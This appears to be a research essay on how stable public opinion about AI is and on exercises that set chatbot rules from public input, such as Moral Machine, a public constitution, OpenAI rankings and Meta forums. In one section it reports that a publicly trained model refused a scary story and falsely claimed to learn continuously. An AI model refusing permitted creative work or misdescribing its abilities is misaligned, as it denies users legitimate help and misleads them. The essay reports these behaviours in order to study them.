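Scores on general questionnaires are more consistent over time than answers to single hard cases, with a correlation of 0.80 over a month for ATTARI-12 and 0.66 over a week for the dilemmas. But the number of questions may explain the whole difference. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe an earlier study in which Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's verdicts on five dilemmas and found a correlation of 0.66 after at least eight days. By the formula above, averaging twelve such dilemmas would give about 0.82, slightly more than the AI questionnaire. This comparison is rough because the studies involved different people and subjects, but it gives no evidence that general attitudes are inherently more stable.

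The difficulty of the case seems to matter more. People gave the same verdict on the easy kidney cases 99% of the time, although each was a single question about two strangers. A developer could probably rely on one answer from each person when nearly everyone finds a case clear, but would do better to ask several related questions, or the same question on several days, when a case divides people.

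None of these studies asked the same people about both AI in general and particular cases, or tracked their views on AI policy. Pew's surveys do not fill that gap. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) compared four of these surveys from 2021 to 2024 and found nine AI topics that appeared more than once. Only two topics appeared in three surveys, which was too few for a formal model of change over time. Six of the nine concerned fairness to particular groups, and none concerned regulation.

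Battiston and colleagues may already have some of the missing data, because they interviewed people again to check whether the effects of the politicians' statements lasted. Counting how many people in the control group changed their answers would give a first estimate of how stable views on AI policy are, though separating noise from real changes of mind would take a third interview.

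## What happens when the public is asked how AI systems should behave

People's general opinions of AI are little help to a developer deciding how a system should behave. Someone can believe that AI is bad for society and still want a chatbot to write her a horror story. Researchers and companies have therefore asked the public for something closer to instructions. They have had people choose between outcomes, vote on rules, rank AI replies and discuss proposals over a weekend. Each format leaves out something people might want to say, which can change the instructions a developer receives.

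### Whom a driverless car should spare

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected almost 40 million decisions from more than two million people through an online game. In each round, a driverless car was about to crash and could save only one of two groups. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 rounds. The groups could differ in several ways at once, such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each feature mattered, averaged over all the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so players saved the young in about three out of four such choices.

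Players could not say that age should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered in a split-ballot experiment with 2,352 American and British adults. They asked one group whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. If the two groups were alike, at least 85% of people would have chosen to save women in one format and asked for equal treatment in the other.

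Most of the people who saved women probably had a slight preference for doing so and, knowing nothing else about the victims, used it to break the tie. They were not guessing, because guesses would have split about evenly. A forced choice can produce a huge majority from a reason that matters little to anyone. Because respondents share this error, even 40 million decisions cannot average it out.

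Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method can affect the results but objected to the wording of the new option, which, unlike the other two, did not contain the word "kill". They pointed out that Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

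Bigman and Gray had already tested a less flattering wording of the equal-treatment option on 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study on half of the questions, but large majorities still chose it for sex, fitness and status. Awad and colleagues attribute the drop to framing, but some of it may come from the sample, because the first study used quasi-representative samples from two countries and the second used an American online panel.

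Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a third format. After the game, players could set a slider for each feature. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The table compares the three formats.

| Feature | Choices between accidents | Questions with an equal-treatment option | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strong preference for saving more | Most chose to save more | Save more |
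| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equal treatment | Save the young |
| Crossing legally | Strong preference for the law-abiding | Equal treatment led at first, but 53% spared the law-abiding in the reworded version | Save the law-abiding |
| Social status | Preference for high status | 85% chose equal treatment (reworded version) | Equal treatment |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | 89% chose equal treatment (reworded version) | Equal treatment |
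| Sex | Weak preference for women | 98% chose equal treatment (93% in the reworded version) | Equal treatment |

A regulator could be fairly confident that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore sex and fitness. Age is harder, because most people chose equal treatment in one format, while most players favored the young in the other two. The sliders may have exaggerated the preference for the young, since each started at the position that the player's choices in the game suggested. But the pattern was the same among players who moved the relevant slider.

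The two research teams were also partly answering different questions. A German ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that such a rule would meet a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child, but they did not say that regulators should follow the players' choices. A forced choice may predict that anger quite well, but it is a poor guide to the rule people would choose in advance. When Bigman and Gray offered another sample two kinds of car, 89.9% chose the one that ignored personal features.

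### A constitution from public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements.

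In early trials without example statements, people were often confused and made irrelevant suggestions, so the researchers wrote 21 statements to start with. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. Both problems suggest that many people had no view on how a chatbot should behave before they were asked.

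Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not fulfill. To keep the larger side from simply outvoting the smaller one, Huang and colleagues used the voting patterns to sort people into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They then scored each statement as

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

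If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support a statement, it scores only 0.59, although about 85% of all participants support it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, so the first statement would get in and the second would not.

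*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, points out that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller opinion group but does little for a minority whose members are spread across both groups, such as followers of a small religion.

People mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. The statements that divided the groups included one about putting the common good ahead of individual rights and one about putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both came from the researchers' starting list, and agreeing with either meant giving something up.

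Most of the successful statements involved no such trade-off. The final constitution included instructions to choose the reply that is "most respectful", "as smart as possible" or "least scary", and hardly anyone would vote against these. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the kind of statement people wrote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

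Chance also affected which statements got into the constitution. If the votes were spread evenly, about 140 people judged each statement, only about 50 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, a score near the cutoff could easily be off by 0.1. The median score was 0.70, just below the cutoff, so a second round of voting would probably have produced a noticeably different constitution. Huang and colleagues report no second round and no test of other wordings. But participants had submitted several near-duplicates, such as "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". The researchers published the data, so comparing the votes on such pairs would be an easy way to test the effect of wording.

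The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on language and math tests, and the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But some of its replies were probably not what the voters had in mind. For example, it refused to write a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote one. Huang and colleagues trace the refusal to the "least scary" principle, whose supporters may well have been thinking of threatening machines rather than horror stories.

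Another principle favored replies that show learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. In fact it could not learn from its conversations, and several other principles required honesty. These examples show how much a principle's meaning can change between the public's vote and the model's reply. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because Huang and colleagues chose prompts that would bring out differences between the models.

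### Ranking finished replies

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided this problem by asking people about replies instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, which excludes much of the world.

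The company wanted to know whether these rankings matched its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

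It is hard to say whether 80% is a good result. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, choosing at random would have scored 50%. The maximum is also well below 100%, because no single ranking can match everyone's choices when people disagree. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, a rulebook that always matched the majority would score 80%.

People's own inconsistency lowers the maximum further, as it did for models of the kidney decisions. OpenAI picked prompts where the best reply was debatable, and people are likely to waver on these too. The company reports no repeated rankings, so the missing 20% could be disagreement with the Model Spec, disagreement among the participants or noise.

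The AI model that did the ranking also adds uncertainty. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect that training rather than the text of the Model Spec.

OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views. In one method, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher sometimes noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

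OpenAI's internal review adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company had reasons not to follow the rankings automatically. Participants could judge sexual content without having to think about children's safety or emotional dependence. They also judged single political replies, whereas OpenAI has to consider what happens if someone uses its model to persuade millions of people. But OpenAI did not ask participants about the final proposals, so it cannot be sure it understood what they wanted. Someone who wants a model to reply bluntly to one conspiracy theorist may not want a general rule in favor of bluntness.

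### A weekend of discussion

The public constitution and OpenAI's exercise both collected mostly raw opinion. In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to collect informed opinion on chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read arguments for and against a series of proposals. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals in small video groups and questioned experts. They rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating.

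A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions. The organizers assigned people who had expressed interest to one group or the other. Only 39% of those invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants may have been unusually keen. Before the discussions, participants and the control group already differed on 13 of 36 proposals in Germany, but on only one in the United States.

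The table gives the American results for eight proposals. The fourth column shows how much more the participants' average rating changed than the control group's did. The last column lists every country where this difference was statistically significant.

| Proposal | In favor before | In favor after | Change beyond control group (0–10 scale) | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 44% | 34% | −0.60 | Brazil, Spain, US |
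| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 67% | 78% | +0.51 | Brazil, Spain, US |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 23% | 19% | −0.42 | Brazil |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 47% | 52% | −0.30 | Spain |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 68% | 73% | +0.25 | Germany |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user knows | 37% | 37% | +0.11 | Germany |
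| Allow replies that some may find offensive if the user knows | 45% | 51% | +0.33 | Brazil |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 63% | 67% | +0.09 | None |

Opinions changed most clearly on openness and control over data. After the discussions, people were less willing to let chatbots use past conversations secretly, and more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete those conversations. Opinions on romance and offensiveness changed less, and the direction varied by country. For example, Brazilians became less willing to allow offensive replies even if users knew about them, while Americans, if anything, became more willing.

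Americans also changed their minds about how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. The share who wanted a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and the share who wanted one every few questions rose from 27% to 37%. In Spain, support for constant reminders fell from 22% to 6%. Constant reminders may have seemed like a sensible precaution to participants before others in their group described reading them.

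American support for humanlike chatbots that identify themselves rose by five points after the discussions, but the control group's average rating rose even more, so the increase cannot be attributed to the discussions.

Across all four countries and 36 proposals, 30 of the 144 changes in average ratings differed significantly from those in the control group. Chance alone would produce about seven such differences. The discussions evidently had some effect, but most average ratings did not clearly move. Briefed and unbriefed voters likewise gave similar answers on AI regulation. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged ratings matter too, because people kept those views after hearing the arguments against them.

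Some of the apparent changes of mind came from people forming a view. The share of Germans who wanted chatbots meant for information to be predictable rose from 63% to 75%, while "don't know" answers fell from 14% to 3% and disagreement stayed at about 10%. Most of the new support seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion.

The control group answered the same questions twice without a discussion. Only 13 of its 144 average ratings changed significantly, none by more than 0.6 points. The averages were therefore fairly stable, but Chang and colleagues do not report how many individuals changed their answers. As with Pew's flat totals, many could have switched in opposite directions.

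Participants also learned about chatbots and came to view AI somewhat more favorably. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to make things up) rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points across the four countries. Meta, which makes chatbots, stands to gain from more favorable views of AI, although an advisory committee reviewed the briefing materials. The materials may not be the reason for the change, since some participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys.

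Meta said it was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants discussed how agents should personalize what they do and interact with users (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*).

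More companies have since joined. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 discussion among 503 people in India and the United States, which also involved Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. The forum asked participants how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Answers to the second question may help a company design a product, but they give less guidance on what an agent should refuse to do. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

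### Principles and particular cases

A general proposal from the 2023 forum would let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds, whether or not they are informed. A more specific one would let informed users do anything they like, "including romantic relationships". Anyone who accepts the first should normally accept the second, since romance with a chatbot is legal and the second adds the safeguard that users be informed. Yet before the discussions, 65% of Brazilians favored the first and 38% the second. The gap was 24 points in Germany, 20 in Spain and 9 in the United States.

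Many people who supported the general proposal had presumably not thought of romance. If so, discussion should bring ratings of the general and specific proposals closer together. The table shows how many points higher people rated the general proposal on the 0–10 scale.

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
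| Germany | 2.15 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Spain | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| United States | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

The gap between people's principles and their judgments of cases shrank among discussion participants in every country, but it also shrank in every control group. In Brazil and Spain, it shrank more in the control group than among participants. German participants had the largest drop of any country's participants, but they started with an unusually large gap and ended level with their control group. So there is little evidence that a weekend of discussion narrows the gap more than answering the survey twice does.

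The Moral Machine data look more encouraging. The preferences players set on sliders broadly matched their choices between accidents on eight of the nine features. The exception was social status. Players favored high-status characters in the game but asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed a bias people would not want a car to act on. But the sliders came straight after the game and started from each player's choices, so they probably overstate how well people's principles match their decisions in specific cases.

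A developer who finds a mismatch between a general principle and people's judgment of a case cannot assume that the judgment of the case is right. People can endorse a principle without seeing its drawbacks, as they did with "least scary". But when they judge a single case, they can miss the wider effects of a rule, as OpenAI found with political persuasion, or rely on a reason they would reject on reflection. Someone who prefers a flattering reply about her own poem might still vote against a rule that makes chatbots flatter everyone.

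Developers also can't avoid the problem by collecting only principles, because the model has to apply them to cases. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a chatbot relatively harmless, while specific principles gave better control over the details of its behavior. More general instructions from the public therefore leave more to the developer and the model.

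None of these exercises can establish whether people judge concrete replies more consistently than principles. In the kidney studies, how consistently people judged a case depended largely on how hard it was. The same may be true of principles. People might give nearly the same answer each time they are asked about "be honest" but change their answers about "put liberty before the common good". A fair comparison would have to match principles and cases for difficulty.

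OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed both model behavior and proposed rules. This is close to the design needed to compare the two kinds of judgment. Asking the same people again a few weeks later, with some of the rules reworded, would show which kind is more stable and how often the two conflict.

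## Whether unstable opinion should count for less in setting AI behavior

After every public input exercise, someone at a company decides how closely to follow the answers. A skeptic would advise them to give raw opinion little weight, and could argue as follows.

1. Public answers deserve weight in setting AI behavior only insofar as they are a useful signal of what people want.
2. A useful signal must reflect something lasting in people.
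3. Raw answers about AI depend heavily on the question and the moment.
4. Answers that depend heavily on the question and the moment reflect little that lasts.
5. Therefore, raw answers deserve little weight.

Premise 3 holds more for some questions than for others. Changing the format altered college graduates' estimates of extinction risk by a factor of several hundred thousand, but three introductions to a question about pausing AI development changed support by at most three points. A skeptic would therefore need evidence about each question before discounting the answers to it.

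Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* about the people who rate chatbot replies for developers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on such ratings.) They complain that AI researchers have spent years refining how to combine ratings but have hardly asked whether the ratings express real preferences. They think a developer should first look for non-attitudes and give them little or no weight, then decide how to combine the remaining ratings.

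The skeptic's case gets stronger when the person who words the question has a stake in the result. Suppose, for illustration, that reasonable wordings of one question produce results with a standard deviation of 8 points. A company that tries four wordings and publishes the result it likes best will gain about 8 points on average. If a campaign group does the same in the other direction, their figures will differ by about 16 points on average, though neither asked an obviously slanted question. Critics can't easily expose this by pointing to a neutral wording, because the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, as Revel and Pénigaud emphasize in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025). Publishing all four results would remove most of the advantage.

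A simple count also ignores how little many respondents care. Suppose 60 of 100 users would slightly prefer a chatbot that jokes about religion and 40 would hate it. If each of the 60 gains one unit of satisfaction and each of the 40 loses three, following the majority leaves the group 60 units worse off. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns that averaging people's choices between pairs of replies can hide such dislikes, along with conditions like "if requested". Developers could ask how strongly people feel, but people who know that strong feelings count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Giving each person a fixed number of points to divide among several rules would limit this. Weak preferences are therefore mostly a reason to count opinions differently, and they justify giving opinions less weight only when nobody has measured how much people care.

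### Random and shared error

The damage that instability does to a poll depends on whether people's errors are random or shared. The figures here are again illustrative. Suppose that 60% of people truly favor a rule and that each person has a 15% chance of giving the opposite of her real view. The poll will then show

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57

The majority remains, only three points smaller, even though about 26% of individuals would give two different answers if asked twice, slightly more than the 23% in Jenke and King's surveys. Random flips in people's answers move a result toward 50% but can't push it past 50%, provided that both sides flip equally often and less than half the time.

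A poll can show a false majority if one side flips its answers more often than the other. Suppose 45% of people favor the rule, but 25% of opponents and 10% of supporters flip, perhaps because agreeing with an interviewer is easier than disagreeing. The poll will show 54% in favor.

Under Converse's model, a majority that survives random answering reflects less public support than it appears to. If 30% of people hold a view on a rule, split 60 to 40 in favor, and the rest answer at random with even odds, a poll will show 53% in favor. That majority is on the same side as most people who hold a view, but those who actually favor the rule make up only 18% of the public.

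Shared error can do more damage. A wording that lowers support by 12 points turns 60% into 48%, and a pollster who asks a million people will only measure the wrong figure more precisely. When the wording and the sample both contribute error, the total is

total error = √(wording error² + sampling error²)

The table applies this to results near 50%, with the same 8-point spread between wordings.

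| Design | Wording error | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 1,000 people | 8.0 points | 1.6 points | 8.2 points |
| One wording, 10,000 people | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Four independent wordings, 1,000 people in all | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Four wordings whose errors correlate at 0.5, 1,000 people in all | 6.3 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

Polling ten times as many people barely reduces the error, while splitting the original 1,000 respondents across four wordings of the question roughly halves it. If 60% of people truly favor the rule and the errors follow a bell curve, a poll of 1,000 that uses one wording will wrongly show minority support about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for a poll that uses four.

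The gain from averaging shrinks if the wordings are slanted in the same direction, as they might be if one office wrote all of them. Averaging also depends on the slants balancing out around the right answer, which nobody can check without an agreed neutral wording. The 8-point figure is also a guess. The versions in YouGov's pause experiment differed by much less, and the five general polls that Roser compared differed by more, partly because their questions covered different things.

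Shared error also undermines the best-known argument for trusting large groups, the jury theorem of the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. If each person judges independently and has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time in a group of 1,001 and about 98% of the time in a group of 10,001. But if something lowers each person's chance to 49%, the majority will be right only about 26% of the time in the smaller group and 2% in the larger one, so adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, doubts that real voters' errors are independent, since millions of people can misread the same fact or see the same advertisement.

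### The case for giving knowledgeable people more say

The economist Bryan Caplan based a critique of democracy on public errors that do not cancel out. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *Majority Fools?*, he cites a survey in which 41% of Americans placed foreign aid among the two biggest items in the federal budget, while 14% placed Social Security there. For questions whose answers can't be looked up, he compares the public with experts and adjusts for differences such as income, in case self-interest explains the experts' view. In one comparison, 47% of the public called excessive immigration a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all.

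Caplan thinks ignorance cannot explain this pattern, because ignorant people should be unsure, whereas voters are confident and lean the same way. He argues that people hold some false beliefs about politics because those beliefs feel good and do the believer almost no harm, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. He would leave more decisions to markets, and he also suggests giving college graduates an extra vote and economists a veto over legislation.

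Caplan's complaint differs from the argument from instability because it would apply even to a public that gave the same wrong answer every year. In place of premise 2, his argument requires that a useful signal be accurate, and it also requires experts who probably know the right answer. Such experts exist on whether a developer can make a model refuse a request reliably, but it is much less clear who they would be on whether a chatbot should flirt.

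Jeffrey Friedman, replying to Caplan in the same issue, thought ignorance was the better explanation because most people have never heard the economists' arguments. The disagreement matters in practice to a developer, because a good briefing should correct people who are merely ignorant but do little for people who believe what feels good. Briefings and forums on AI have left most average opinions roughly where they were. Caplan would predict this, but it would also happen if people had not been mistaken.

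The philosopher Jason Brennan argues from rights in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. Under his "competence principle", it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects, by force on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence, or that convicts a man for being a Muslim. The defendant can object even if the same jurors judged all their other cases well, because his freedom is at stake. Brennan concludes that people should have to show some competence before voting, perhaps by passing an exam.

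Critics of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, object that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. Brennan replies that he wants only to keep incompetent people from ruling, not to put experts in charge. He concedes that reasonable people could object to any particular exam for voters, but holds that restricting the vote would still be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

Brennan's principle covers serious decisions that someone imposes by force, so it applies to little of what AI systems do. It could apply to a government system that decides who receives disability benefits, but it does not apply to a chatbot that refuses to write a horror story, because the user can try another chatbot.

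Developers nevertheless already use mild forms of epistocracy. One of the forms listed by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, lets a select body veto what a democratic body has passed. OpenAI did much the same when it internally reviewed the changes it drew from participants' rankings. Anthropic screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, which was a very easy version of Brennan's exam.

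The philosopher David Estlund, also writing in Cato Unbound, accepts that some people judge political questions better than others but doubts that any public test can identify them. An exam can test whether someone knows how to slow inflation, but voters must also decide when slowing it is worth the harm it causes, which is partly a moral question. (One possible response is to let the public choose the goals and experts choose how to reach them.) Educated voters may also differ from everyone else in ways that do harm. Estlund points out that in the decades before 1949, giving American graduates extra votes would have made the electorate whiter and more male, with no obvious benefit for racial justice.

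This worry is at least as serious for AI, because some groups score much higher than others on the available quizzes. Weighting people by whether they know what "LLM" stands for would give Generation Z more than three times as much say per person as baby boomers, even though knowing the abbreviation has nothing to do with judging how a chatbot should treat a grieving widow.

### What people would think if they knew more

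Statistical methods can get around the demographic problem. Bleeding Heart Libertarians describes a "government by simulated oracle" in which everyone votes and takes a short quiz, and officials weight the votes by knowledge, possibly adjusting for race, income and sex. Political scientists have used a related method to estimate how a better-informed public would have voted. They measure what each person knows, estimate how choices vary with knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, and predict each person's choice at the highest level of knowledge. For example, if poorly informed retired women favor a candidate by 60 to 40 but well-informed retired women split evenly, the method counts all retired women as evenly split.

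*Uninformed votes* (Bartels, 1996) compared votes in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with estimates of how fully informed voters would have voted. Individual vote probabilities differed from those estimates by about 10 percentage points on average. Overall, incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels later put the average gap in the popular vote at three points. Independent errors would nearly cancel out among tens of millions of voters, so if the method is sound, those three points reflect errors that voters shared. When other researchers extended his model to include turnout, they found that few votes changed and that those changes mostly averaged out.

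Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the same idea to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that low and unevenly distributed knowledge could distort polls considerably, making the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were equally well informed. Pollsters therefore can't correct for this by shifting every result in the same direction.

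These simulations assume that people who learned more would come to agree with similar people who already know more. But an unmeasured trait, such as a taste for argument, might have led knowledgeable people both to study politics and to hold their opinions. Caplan reports in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* (Bet On It) that Robert Erikson, who had reanalyzed Converse's panel, was one of the skeptics.

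A much cruder calculation for AI, based on the top scorers in Pew's 2022 quiz, lowers the estimate of public concern by seven points. Corrections of three to seven points could change a developer's decision when the public splits 52 to 48, but not when it splits 75 to 25.

### When the direction is firm

Defenders of public opinion can deny premise 4, that answers which change with the question and the moment reflect little that lasts. A developer deciding whether to adopt a rule mainly needs to know which side is larger, and that may stay the same while the percentages change. The negative side led in all five of Roser's polls, even though their percentages varied widely. Opinion in the public as a whole can also be steadier than the opinions of its members. Druckman and Thomas Leeper argue in their essay *Is Public Opinion Stable?* that the answer depends largely on whether one looks at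 the public as a whole or at individuals.

This reply works when a majority is much larger than any plausible wording effect, as with Americans' preference for safety over innovation and their expectation of job losses. It doesn't work for closer questions, which are often the ones where developers most need guidance. In Meta's forum, for example, between 37% and 47% of Americans initially favored proposals on romantic, humanlike and offensive chatbots, so a modest wording change could have produced a majority for or against each one.

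Even when a majority is large, a developer can be confident of the direction of public opinion only after asking in several formats. The huge majority for saving women in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice question disappeared once people could ask for equal treatment.

### Raters and experts are unsteady too

If a developer gives public opinion less weight, someone else's judgment will count for more, often that of the developer's own staff, outside experts or paid raters. The skeptic has to show that their judgment is steadier than the public's. This reply challenges the assumption that discounting the public would improve the rules, but it does not dispute any of the four premises.

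Ghafouri and colleagues provide the best evidence on how consistent raters are. They searched two datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM cases. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

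The corresponding figure for PluriHarms was 36%, but that overstates the problem, because in four of the seven pairs of requests one was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by the same means.

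Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters were more permissive. Raters in the more consistent half scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency skews ratings in one direction and will not average out. The scale may explain part of the link, though, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself and will look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better model.

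Ratings can also conflict with what people say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that truthfulness was the value people requested most, yet they sometimes picked the answer with more errors, presumably without noticing them. A developer who trained a model on those choices could make the model less truthful while believing they were following people's wishes. For truthfulness, asking people for principles may work better than collecting their ratings.

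AI researchers' forecasts also changed with the format of the question, so experts have the same problem. The reply therefore works against anyone who would simply give the public's share of influence to raters or, on questions of value, to experts. It does not make public opinion more reliable, and it does not apply to technical questions on which experts can check their answers.

### Equal standing

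A voter who changed her mind twice on election day has the same vote as one who has supported the same party for forty years, because both will be governed by the winner. If people have a similar claim to a say in how AI systems treat them, premise 1 is false, and their answers deserve weight even when those answers are a poor signal of what they want. Superior knowledge does not cancel that claim because, as Estlund puts it, knowing what is best does not entitle anyone to rule others.

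*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines what it would take to apply this argument to AI. Reasonable people disagree about how AI should behave, and nobody can prove their own view correct. A developer that imposes its view therefore cannot defend itself by claiming that its view is correct, but it might be able to by giving everyone affected a say. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly holds that a democratic process can show that people have actively endorsed a principle.

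Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of the argument rests on coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. The developer is forcing its values on the user if this assistant is the only practical way to shop, but not if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the store. Whether AI rules coerce people therefore depends partly on how much competition AI systems face, and regulators might reduce coercion by preventing monopolies, without asking the public about any rule. Brennan's argument is limited in the same way, because it also starts from decisions that people cannot escape.

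Democratic procedures also need justification, because someone has to decide who votes and how to count the votes, and people may reasonably disagree about that too. Steingrüber and Baum add that people with deep disagreements may agree only on a bare minimum, which leaves the developer to fill in the rest. Anthropic's public constitution, which left conflicts between principles to the model, is a fair example. They conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two.

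A fair procedure can still produce a bad rule. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) observes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. So people's equal standing gives a developer a reason to listen to them, but does not require the developer to adopt whatever they say.

The reply defeats premise 1, but it supports giving people a vote more than it supports copying a poll. Most people never take part in a given poll, and those who do seldom know that their answers may become rules. Wording effects can also undermine equal standing, because if the choice between two reasonable wordings decides whether a rule wins, the person who chose the wording had more influence than any respondent. A developer that takes equality seriously would have to let people help write the questions, as Anthropic partly did, and contest the results.

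### Preferences that politics creates

Premise 2, that a useful signal must reflect something lasting, fits a familiar view of democracy in which people form preferences and representatives then respond to them. Achen feared that democratic theory would lose its starting point if voters had no meaningful views. The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks it was the wrong starting point, objecting that the usual view assumes citizens "form and fix their preferences" before they engage with politics (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?*, 2022).

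According to Disch, in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, research on how citizens learn suggests that political groups form and define their interests in response to what representatives say and propose. For example, parents whose children talk to AI companions may have no shared position until a senator proposes an age limit and they come to support or oppose it. Their opinion is still their own, even though it is new and depends on her proposal.

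Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, argues that researchers who are dismayed to find that context shapes preferences should blame their own expectation that preferences come first, rather than the public. She would judge representation by its "reflexivity", roughly whether the system gives people occasions to examine and challenge the claims others make on their behalf.

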